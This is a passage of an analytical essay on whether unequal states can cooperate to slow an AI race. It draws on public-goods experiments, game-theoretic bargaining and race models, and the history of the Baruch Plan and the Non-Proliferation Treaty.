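All this assumes that states respond only to costs and benefits. Experiments can test whether people with unequal resources behave this way. According to the review in *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality*, theorists have shown that small redistributions of wealth should leave the total supply of a public good unchanged, because the contributors who gain money give correspondingly more. The experimental evidence is mixed. Several studies found lower contributions in unequal groups, and one found significantly lower contributions under strong inequality than under mild inequality.

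Most of these experiments use ordinary public goods. The ones that most resemble a global catastrophe set a threshold for total contributions, and the players can lose money if they fail to reach it. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, put 240 students in Magdeburg into 40 groups of six. Each student had €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, all six had a 50 percent chance of losing it.

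A computer set the contributions in the first three rounds. In equal groups it took €2 per round from each player. In unequal groups it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" began the active rounds with €28 and the "rich" with €40. The common account held €36 either way. Half of the groups could also make non-binding announcements, twice during the game, of how much they planned to give.

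| Groups that reached the target | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have hurt and communication to have helped, but each condition had only ten groups. If inequality made no difference, chance alone would produce a drop at least as large as the one from five to two about 17 percent of the time. The evidence that pledges helped is stronger, since the corresponding probability for the rise from two to six is 8.5 percent, but that still misses the usual 5 percent standard.

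The players' behaviour gives more insight into why groups failed. A poor player who gave €2 in every remaining round ended with €14 if the group succeeded. If nobody gave anything in those rounds, a poor player could also expect €14, half of €28. Equal sacrifice from that point on therefore gained the poor nothing, while the rich got €26 instead of an expected €20. To give the poor a reason to take part, the rich had to share some of that extra €6.

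In successful groups, rich and poor players had each contributed about €20 by the end of the game, which cancelled out the inequality that the computer had created. In failing groups, the rich contributed €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17, though most of the poor players' share came from the rounds that the computer had played for them. Rich players already gave more in their first free move in groups that went on to succeed (€3.17) than in groups that failed (€2.06). Tavoni and colleagues write that the poor were not willing to compensate for the rich players' inaction.

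This is nearly the reverse of the small exploiting the great. Olson's large party contributes because doing so is worthwhile for it whatever the others do. In this game no rich player could reach the target alone, so each had to persuade others to contribute, and fairness became part of the problem. Rich and poor players also disagreed about what was fair. When asked afterwards whether the rich should contribute more in the active rounds, 90 percent of the poor agreed, but only 62 percent of the rich did.

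Pledges probably worked because they let the rich show early that they would pay more. Players mostly kept their word, and groups whose contributions stayed close to their pledges were more likely to succeed. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a later experiment in which communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups. Communication worked by helping the more cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, and had no effect on genuine free riders.

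Rich players sometimes cover the whole shortfall. The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues ran a similar game with 57 groups of six. Each rich player had €40 to spend and another €60 at stake, while each poor player had €20 to spend and another €30 at stake. Groups again needed to raise €120, and those that failed had a 90 percent chance of losing the money at stake. All of the all-rich groups succeeded, as did about 60 percent of the mixed groups, but none of the all-poor groups succeeded in the basic game.

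The all-poor groups failed although success would have left them better off. Each member had to give all €20 of their spending money to finish with €30 instead of an expected €23. Their difficulty was poverty more than inequality, since everyone in the group had the same amount. The rich had much more to protect. Three rich players in a mixed group could have met the target alone by spending all €40 each. They would have finished with €60 each, compared with an expected €46 if everyone had given nothing, so together they satisfied Olson's condition.

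The rich gave extra to groups with poor players only when the danger was near. In the basic game, they gave no more in mixed groups than among themselves. In another version, groups that had not collected €60 by the halfway point faced a 20 percent chance in each later round of losing a tenth of their money. In that version, the rich gave more in mixed groups than among themselves, and the less the poor gave, the more the rich gave. Almost all mixed groups met the halfway target, and two-thirds met the final one. Two-thirds is barely better than 60 percent, so the nearer danger mainly changed who paid and when.

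Other experiments found less generosity. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* examined whether the poor would exploit the rich in unequal groups facing a collective climate risk. European Scientist's *Do wealthy people contribute less to the fight against climate change* reports that participants with fewer resources contributed significantly more, and that an algorithm sorted the richest participants into a "greedy cluster".

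### When inequality takes away leverage

In a game that repeats, players can also keep one another honest by threatening to stop contributing. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, worked out how much inequality this threat can survive. For two players, full cooperation is possible only if each of them satisfies

δ × (r₂ / 2) × e₂ ≥ (1 − r₁ / 2) × e₁,

where e₁ is the player's own income per round and e₂ the partner's. The r terms are productivities, meaning the amount of public good that each unit of a player's money produces, and δ is the chance that there will be another round. The right side is what a player saves by contributing nothing this round. The left side is what the player can expect to lose when the partner retaliates by contributing nothing in future.

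If both productivities are 1.6, the condition becomes 0.8 × δ × e₂ ≥ 0.2 × e₁. The richer player can then have up to four times the poorer player's income if another round is certain (δ = 1), but twice as much if the chance is one in two (δ = 0.5). Above the limit, cooperation breaks down because the richer player would lose too little if the poorer one stopped contributing. Hauser and colleagues proved that some such limit exists in every game of this kind. The limit is lower when δ is lower, and a state that expects to win an AI race outright has little reason to count on another round.

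Below the limit, inequality can help cooperation if the richer player is also the more productive one. Hauser and colleagues tested this online with 436 participants, who played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. Pairs in which the more productive player had the larger income contributed substantially more than pairs in which the less productive player did, and they produced the largest gains of all five conditions. The formula explains the difference. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 and incomes of three to one, cooperation is possible if the richer player is the more productive one, but otherwise impossible even if the game never ends.

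Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the test in person with more than 1,600 participants in Beijing. In the two-player version, both players gave everything they had in 43.5 percent of rounds when the richer player was also the more productive one, and in only 18.3 percent when the richer player was not. But in these games every extra contribution added the same benefit. When the players had to reach a threshold, unequal incomes lowered the success rate no matter which player was more productive. Many of the unequal pairs gave too much or too little in the early rounds. Wang and colleagues think this was because some players considered equal amounts fair and others equal proportions. With four players instead of two, inequality had the same effects on the groups' total gains.

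The type of good therefore matters for AI as well. Safety research often adds up bit by bit, and the countries with the most compute also have many of the most capable researchers, so some concentration may make joint research more productive. An agreement to keep a dangerous activity below a limit is more like a threshold good. Unequal states must first agree on how to divide the burden, and the experiments suggest they get stuck at that step.

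Computer models let researchers try larger groups and more rounds than they could with people. In 2014, Vasconcelos and colleagues built a model in which rich and poor countries face a shared climate risk. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (Pacheco and Santos, 2024) extends it. The extended model has 200 countries, 20 percent of them rich. Rich countries have four times the wealth of poor ones and contribute four times as much when they cooperate. The countries meet in random groups of six, and each group must collect three times the average contribution. So one rich and one poor country can meet the target together, but without any rich country, five of the six have to contribute.

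Countries in the model copy strategies that have done well for others. Over time about 83 percent of the rich and 78 percent of the poor contribute, and 84 percent of groups succeed. The results depend almost entirely on how quickly rich countries stop perceiving a risk as things improve, and how quickly poor countries do so hardly matters. If rich countries copy only the rich and poor countries only the poor, the rich go on contributing but only a quarter of the poor do. A few poor countries that contribute unconditionally can offset much of this damage. The finding about imitation may not hold generally, since Wisniewski, Zdyrski and Fu (2026), in *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models*, found conditions in which copying one's own group can prevent catastrophe.

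### From students to governments

Christian Hilbe, who helped research unequal pairs, told Nautilus that "by solving the simple model, we don't solve the climate change problem", and that the aim is to understand some of the strategy involved. Milinski was more confident about his group's game. The Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* quotes him as saying that it "could be a huge mistake to dismiss our findings".

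Some results should carry over to states better than others. Hauser and colleagues' limit on inequality follows from the incentives alone, so it applies to any parties that weigh present gains against future losses. The disagreement about fairness also appears outside the lab: Tavoni and colleagues note that other researchers have found the same self-serving bias in real climate negotiations. The exact success rates probably mean very little for states, because the players were anonymous individuals who risked a few tens of euros, while governments must consider voters, companies and armies. A student who is "poor" for an hour may also behave more generously than a government that is short of money.

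The players also knew exactly where the threshold was, whereas no one knows how much AI development is too much, or whether there is a single threshold. Tavoni and colleagues warn that climate change also involves great uncertainty, and that gradual effects can worsen free riding. Uncertainty may also make pledges less effective. In a game with a known threshold, keeping a promise is often in a player's own interest, but a developer that secretly breaks a promise to slow down might gain a great deal.

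The experiments also cover a much narrower range of inequality than exists in AI. The rich had 1.4 times as much as the poor at the start of the active rounds in Tavoni and colleagues' game, twice as much in Milinski's, and three times as much in the unequal pairs. The ratio in Pacheco and Santos's model is four. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, and hundreds of times as much as most other countries. In the worked example above, cooperation could be sustained only up to a ratio of four to one. That limit depends on the productivities chosen, so it can't be applied directly to states, but these experiments don't show that cooperation can be sustained at seven to one.

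The largest difference is in what wealth could buy. Rich students could only give their money to the group or keep it. They couldn't use it to win the game outright, escape the disaster the others faced, or stop poorer students from playing.

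## How does the size of the leader's lead change its willingness to make a deal?

Unlike the rich students, a government that leads in AI can try to win outright. Whether it would rather negotiate depends on how it expects a race to turn out. The political scientist James Fearon analysed the same choice between fighting and negotiating in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so if two states can divide what they both want, some division would leave both better off than a war would. Fearon then asked why states so often fail to agree on one.

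His reasoning also applies to a race. Suppose the benefits of transformative AI are worth 1 in total, and two states can either race for them or divide them by agreement. Racing carries a 0.2 chance of ruin, which leaves both with nothing. If they avoid ruin, the leader wins with probability 0.9. The leader can therefore expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a race and the laggard 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which makes 0.80 in total. An agreement that removes the danger gives the two states the other 0.20 to share. Any deal that gives the leader between 0.72 and 0.92 is better for both than racing.

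A larger or smaller lead changes what each side expects, but the amount to share stays the same.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader expects | Laggard expects | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.20 |

The gain from a deal comes entirely from the danger it removes, which in this example is the same whoever is ahead. But the size of the lead does limit which deals are possible. An equal split gives each side 0.50, so a leader should accept it only if its chance of winning is below 62.5 percent. The example also values ruin at 0, the same as losing. If ruin is worth −1 instead, the leader expects 0.52 without a deal and the laggard expects −0.12, which leaves a gain of 0.60 to share.

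If both states think racing is safe, they expect 0.90 and 0.10 from it and have nothing to gain from a deal. But suppose the leader thinks racing is safe and the laggard still sees a 0.2 chance of ruin. The leader then wants at least 0.90 from a deal and the laggard at least 0.08, which leaves a gain of only 0.02. Between evenly matched states, the same disagreement would leave 0.10. The gain from a deal is the average of the two states' estimates of the danger, weighted by each state's chance of winning. When the leader's chance is 0.9, its estimate counts nine times as much as the laggard's, so whether a deal is worthwhile depends mostly on what the leader believes about the risk.

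### Why rivals can miss a deal that would help both

Each state knows things about its own AI programme that its rival doesn't, so their estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to more than 1. If racing carries a 0.2 chance of ruin, they can still agree as long as those estimates add up to less than 1.25. If the leader puts its chance at 0.9 and the laggard puts its own at 0.3, a deal can give each what it expects from racing and leave 0.04 to share. If the laggard puts its chance at 0.4, the two together want 1.04, which is more than the total of 1, so no deal is possible.

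Exchanging information may not solve this, because a laggard can demand a larger share by exaggerating its progress, which gives the leader reason to doubt what it hears. A leader that shows its models to prove its lead may also lose some of that lead. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman that attributes the rarity of arms control to a similar problem, which is that inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Secrecy matters between companies too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it deploys a system, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that such hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

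Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty is the main danger. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, she argues that states are most likely to misjudge one another during a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself the problem, because it pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. The two claims are compatible, since a faster race could reduce disagreement about who is winning and still raise the chance of catastrophe.

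Even two states that agree about the odds may not trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose they agree on a share of 0.85 for the leader and 0.15 for the laggard, and the leader continues its research under agreed safety limits. A few years later, the leader's chance of winning a race has risen from 0.90 to 0.99, so the laggard can expect only 0.008 from racing. The leader can now cut the laggard's share from 0.15 to 0.01, and the laggard would still do better to accept than to race. No court can hold the leader to its original promise. This is the most serious form of the commitment problem for AI, because a lead could grow very quickly if AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

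A laggard that expects this may act while it still can. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, considers preventive attack the route to war most relevant to an AGI race. An attacker could fire missiles at data centres, but it could also use sabotage, cyberattacks or the assassination of researchers, and might hope to remain anonymous. Mueller compares a state facing decisive defeat to Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He adds that a leader might also attack to preserve its advantage.

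The possibility of sabotage increases what the leader must offer to get a deal. If a successful attack would make the race even again, the laggard could expect 0.40 from racing instead of 0.08, minus its losses from the attack and any retaliation. An offer of 0.10 would then be much less attractive. This is one reason Mueller suggests that states use reassurance and rewards alongside defences and threats. A leader also can't use its technical lead alone to work out the smallest offer the laggard would accept.

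### How much a lead can win

In his own contribution to the collection, Fearon questions how much a state would gain by getting AGI first. He doubts that it could militarily dominate a state with well-protected nuclear weapons, although many writers assume it could. A disarming first strike would have to destroy or disable submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden weapons at almost the same time. That would take thousands of uncertain steps, and no one could test the plan under realistic conditions. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough, because the other side could smuggle bombs into the country or deliver them by underwater drone.

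Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make North Korea stop developing its own. Fearon compares conventional conflict between major powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Nuclear conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker.

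The bargaining example can include this protection. Suppose nuclear weapons secure 0.3 of the total value for each state, in the form of its territory and government, so the race decides only who gets the remaining 0.4. The leader then expects 0.8 × (0.30 + 0.36) = 0.528 and the laggard 0.8 × (0.30 + 0.04) = 0.272. A deal would still give the two an extra 0.20 to share, but that is now half of the amount at stake in the race, compared with a fifth before. The leader has less to gain from racing, and the laggard has less reason to attack out of desperation.

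Fearon's argument seems strong for the United States and China, but it doesn't apply to most countries, because they have no nuclear weapons. He also expects that AGI could help its first users seize marginal territory, even if it couldn't help them conquer a nuclear power. Leaders may not share his view, either. Mueller stresses that decisions to attack depend on what leaders believe AI can do, so a mistaken belief that AGI will defeat nuclear deterrence could be as dangerous as a real ability to defeat it.

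### How a lead affects caution

Fearon's logic explains when a deal would be worthwhile, but it treats the chance of ruin as fixed. In practice, that chance depends on how much care the competitors take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential early model of how they choose that level of care. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. If the winner's precaution is 0.7, its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams.

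When the teams know each other's skill, the leader's level of precaution in equilibrium is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a precaution of 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. If it were more careful, its rival would gain by being less careful and overtaking it. At the same enmity, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can take every precaution and still win.

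Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the leader's average lead. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second-best by an average of 1/3 when there are two teams and 1/6 when there are five. At the maximum enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the average risk of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. Leads are also smaller when skill varies less, so the danger is greatest when haste matters more than skill. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmenting the industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

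Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the risks. A team that knows a rival is just behind it knows exactly how much caution to give up. In the bargaining example, better information makes agreement easier, but the teams in this model can't negotiate or punish one another over time, so they can only use information to compete.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology and choose in each period whether to deploy it or keep learning. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it safely. A state that deploys earlier might win, but might also cause a disaster for both. Disaster is always worse than losing, and how bad losing is depends on the enmity between the states.

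In a simplified version, a laggard expects to lose if it waits. Deploying early gives it a 30 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, which counts as a harm of 1. If losing is a harm of only 0.2, early deployment has an expected harm of 0.11 + 0.59 × 0.2 = 0.23, more than the 0.2 from waiting, so the laggard waits. If losing is a harm of 0.8, early deployment has an expected harm of 0.58, so the laggard deploys early. But if it is so far behind that early deployment has only a 2 percent chance of winning, the expected harm rises to 0.81, slightly more than the 0.8 from waiting, so it waits again.

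The most dangerous laggard is therefore hostile and fairly capable. If it catches up, it can become more careful, because more knowledge lets it get the same performance at less risk. A close race can then be safer than an unequal one, but the unequal race is safer if the laggard is less hostile or hopelessly far behind. The leader may also deploy early if it fears that a reckless laggard will otherwise cause a disaster first.

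Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states hold back from deploying the most powerful version of the technology they can build if it carries more than a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy that version at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall danger, although larger cuts eventually lower it. A leader that offers safety research as part of a deal would have to consider how its rival will use that research.

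In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lead can affect the two sides in opposite ways. Each state either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. Their formulas show how bad catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe win, for each state to prefer pausing. When the winner takes all and there is little technological uncertainty, a mutual pause between evenly matched states becomes stable once catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

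If the leader instead has a 90 percent chance of winning, it will join a mutual pause however small the cost of catastrophe. It will even pause while its rival races once that cost is about equal to the value of winning. But the laggard won't pause until the cost reaches 3.7 times that value, because racing is its best hope of catching up. When the cost is between those two levels, the leader pauses and the laggard races. So the larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause but makes a mutual pause harder to reach.

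The leader's willingness depends on how Roussel and colleagues define a pause. In their model, two states that pause can still develop superintelligence, and the leader still wins 90 percent of the time, but without the danger. Pausing slows the leader down but preserves its lead. It would lose much more under a permanent ban or a joint project with equal control, so a leader that supports a temporary pause might reject either of those for the same reason that it would reject an equal split in the bargaining example.

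### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out of the race

A leader could also offer its rival something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models one such offer. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't using it to make weapons.

In the model, two states do research in each period. A discovery brings some immediate benefit and may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research sometimes causes failures that harm both states. Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to competing permanently.

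Under the deal, the leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only the leader tries out new technology, and it shares only what it has already tested. The deal settles in advance which state will have transformative AI, but doesn't stop it from arriving.

Paying the laggard to stay out would be simpler, but such a deal can unravel. While the laggard does no research, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing again shortly before that point, so the leader has reason to stop paying even earlier, which gives the laggard reason to resume racing earlier still. This reasoning can extend back to the start, so that the two never make a deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race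 anyway.

Sharing technology solves this commitment problem by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. But Stafford and Trager found that only payments work in some cases and only sharing works in others. Sharing has the advantage mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far away.

The leader's willingness to share depends on the size of its lead. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research produces a discovery 40 percent of the time, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative. The winner then gains 1 in every later period, and the loser loses 4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather race. If it is two behind, both states accept the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses, because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this pattern the Goldilocks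 effect.

In this example, reducing the harm from losing from 4 to 1 per period makes the deal impossible. The laggard would accept it whatever the size of the lead, but the leader never would, since it has less to fear from a race. When ordinary discoveries bring only small benefits, though, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. Neither state will stay out of the race if those benefits are very large, however big the lead.

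Stafford and Trager count the absence of export controls as a form of technology sharing. American restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment aim instead to widen the gap with China. If the two countries are in the Goldilocks range, very effective restrictions could remove the American government's reason to negotiate. It is hard to tell whether they are, because Stafford and Trager's model measures a lead in discoveries, not in time or compute. Chinese AI models trail by months, and the American lead in compute is about sevenfold.

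The calculation also leaves out other countries, which could lose from a deal that benefits both competitors. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that such a deal may not go far enough to protect these countries from the most dangerous technologies, and may delay technologies that would have helped them.

### Why the models give different answers

| Model | Effect of a larger lead | Assumption that matters most |
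|---|---|---|
| Fearon's logic applied to a race | The leader demands more, but the gain from a deal stays the same | The danger of racing is fixed, and the states can divide the prize |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader takes more precautions | The leader can afford more care without losing |
| Stafford and colleagues | The danger rises if the laggard is hostile and capable, and otherwise falls | A laggard can win by deploying early |
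| Roussel and colleagues | The leader is readier to pause, and the laggard less so | A pause preserves the leader's advantage |
| Stafford and Trager | The leader may refuse to share once it is far enough ahead | Cooperation requires the leader to give something away |

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what cooperation requires of the leader. Armstrong et al. and Roussel et al. treat it as extra care, which is easier to take with a large lead. Stafford and Trager treat it as a concession, which a large lead can make unnecessary. These results are compatible, and together they suggest that a state far ahead of its rivals will be more willing to slow down voluntarily and less willing to share technology or control.

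The models also differ on whether a small advantage decides the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the fastest team always wins, so a tiny cut in precautions can decide the outcome. Stafford and Trager think this exaggerates the danger of competitors knowing their position in the race, because nobody yet knows what steps lead to transformative AI, and a state that knows it is slightly behind can't tell which precautions to skip to get ahead. That uncertainty could disappear as the goal gets closer, which would make Armstrong and colleagues' assumption more realistic.

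All of these models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation because a government facing an election may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical competitors, so it does not examine the effect of a lead.

### A leader that expects to win safely

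People who want to race to superintelligence think that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these premises. Their case for restraint is that anyone who accepts them should also conclude that a race is self-defeating.

Rivals that expect the winner to dominate them have strong reasons to interfere before it succeeds. They may keep up with the project if they can spy on it, or attack it if they can't. The premises also make loss of control more likely, because the sudden leap that a decisive advantage requires would leave little time to develop methods of control, and more serious, because the AI would be able to defeat every army. Even a state that avoided war and kept control of its AI would face the third danger, the concentration of power at home described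 earlier.

The argument is much weaker for a leader confident of avoiding all three dangers. If it puts the chance of each at 10 percent, and they are independent, it has a 73 percent chance of avoiding them all. At 1 percent each, that rises to 97 percent. A leader that puts its risk of losing control at 3 percent, rather than the 10 percent Katzke and Futerman imagined for the United States, would race unless a treaty kept the chance of a secret Chinese project below 3 percent. A confident leader would therefore need very good verification, although Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation" holds for a worried one.

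Ambition makes the problem worse. A leader that cares only about survival has no reason to race against a rival it fully trusts, since even a 3 percent risk is worse than none. A leader that also wants the wealth and influence of victory may race anyway. If failure is worth 0 and mutual restraint is worth 1, a leader with a 97 percent chance of success will race if winning is worth more than 1.03, while one with a 73 percent chance will race only if winning is worth more than 1.37. A confident leader therefore needs very little ambition to turn the assurance game into something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

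*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes a much more competitive world. Its formula for national security rises with a state's own AI capability and falls with its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. The formula leaves out the danger of misaligned AI, because domination by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment is a future one. Some security officials may think this way, but the formula rules out the possibility that states fear a disaster enough to stop.

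Katzke and Futerman's best reply to the confident leader is that safety research doesn't remove the risk of war. Better research can lower a state's risk of losing control of its AI, but it won't reassure a rival that fears domination. It may alarm the rival more, since the project then looks more likely to succeed. So a leader could judge its engineering correctly and still underestimate the overall danger.

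The strength of this reply depends on whether rivals would attack. Mueller thinks China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put the technology to better use. If Fearon is right, war is also less likely, because a state that trusts its nuclear deterrent has less to fear from a rival's AGI. But winning would also be worth less, because if AGI can't overcome rivals' nuclear weapons, the leader can't expect it to provide control over those rivals.

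A deal is also harder to reach when each government trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system would have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 30 percent chance. Each then has a reason to race even if it cares nothing for wealth or power, because it believes that winning would make the world safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "Saviour's Trap" that can arise from such differences in beliefs. Either government might agree to a deal that let it finish first, but its rival would want the same deal.

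## What happened when a few states controlled earlier powerful technologies?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to place atomic energy under an international authority, but the talks failed. Later negotiations over nuclear weapons, satellites and ozone-destroying chemicals did produce lasting agreements, even though a few states or companies again held most of the technology. The concessions those states and companies had to make differed greatly from case to case.

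### The Baruch Plan

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up and end the American nuclear monopoly within four years, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). In March 1946, a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer produced a detailed plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone would be too weak, so they wanted a United Nations body to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no state would have a large head start if the arrangement collapsed.

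Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as the American negotiator, presented a tougher version that June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how, but only after a system of control was working and penalties for violators were in place. Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium.

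The survey would have covered every country, but the Soviet Union had the most to lose from it. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, said the Soviets' only "two cards" were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies. They would have to disclose this information before the United States gave up a single bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have taken the information and then abandoned the process with little loss to themselves.

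Suppose the Soviet Union would lose 1 unit of value by revealing its secrets and gain 3 from American disarmament. It should then agree to reveal its secrets first only if it thinks the chance that the Americans will go on to disarm is above one in three. The survey would have made this commitment problem worse, because the Americans would have had less reason to disarm once they had the information.

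The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, which would have put the risk on the United States. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and each country would set the penalties for violations in its own law. Neither side changed its position over the next six months, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan.

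Baruch spent much of the negotiation fighting over that veto, although it mattered little. As Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, even by going to war.

A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 Stalin approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal, but the Wilson Center warns against reading this as a sign that he wanted a deal, since he also had propaganda reasons to look reasonable.

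Many American officials were no keener, because they expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the skill to use poor uranium. A joke in Washington was that the Russians could never smuggle in a bomb in a suitcase because they had not worked out how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

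Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several sufficient causes. One was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a mortal threat to Stalin. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this mutual vulnerability made the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) possible, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies. Neither superpower could win by racing, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

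The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They keep their weapons, promise not to help others acquire any, and under Article VI must pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and in return has a right to civilian nuclear technology. These members must also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the five don't have to.

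Inspectors can check compliance partly because a bomb needs a known amount of material. They use "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for uranium-235 (Peace Research Center Prague, 2024). If a country's records and stocks differ by that much, it may have diverted enough for a weapon.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside it. Nine is still a small number, but the treaty isn't the only reason. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that most countries weighed the pros and cons of building a bomb and decided against it. The NPT may have influenced that choice by making their neighbours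 less likely to build one, but it's hard to tell how much.

The nuclear-weapon states' commitment to pursue disarmament is the weak part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Article VI sets no deadline for it. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, which these states can present as progress, but none of the five has disarmed. Members review the treaty every five years and last agreed on an outcome in 2010.

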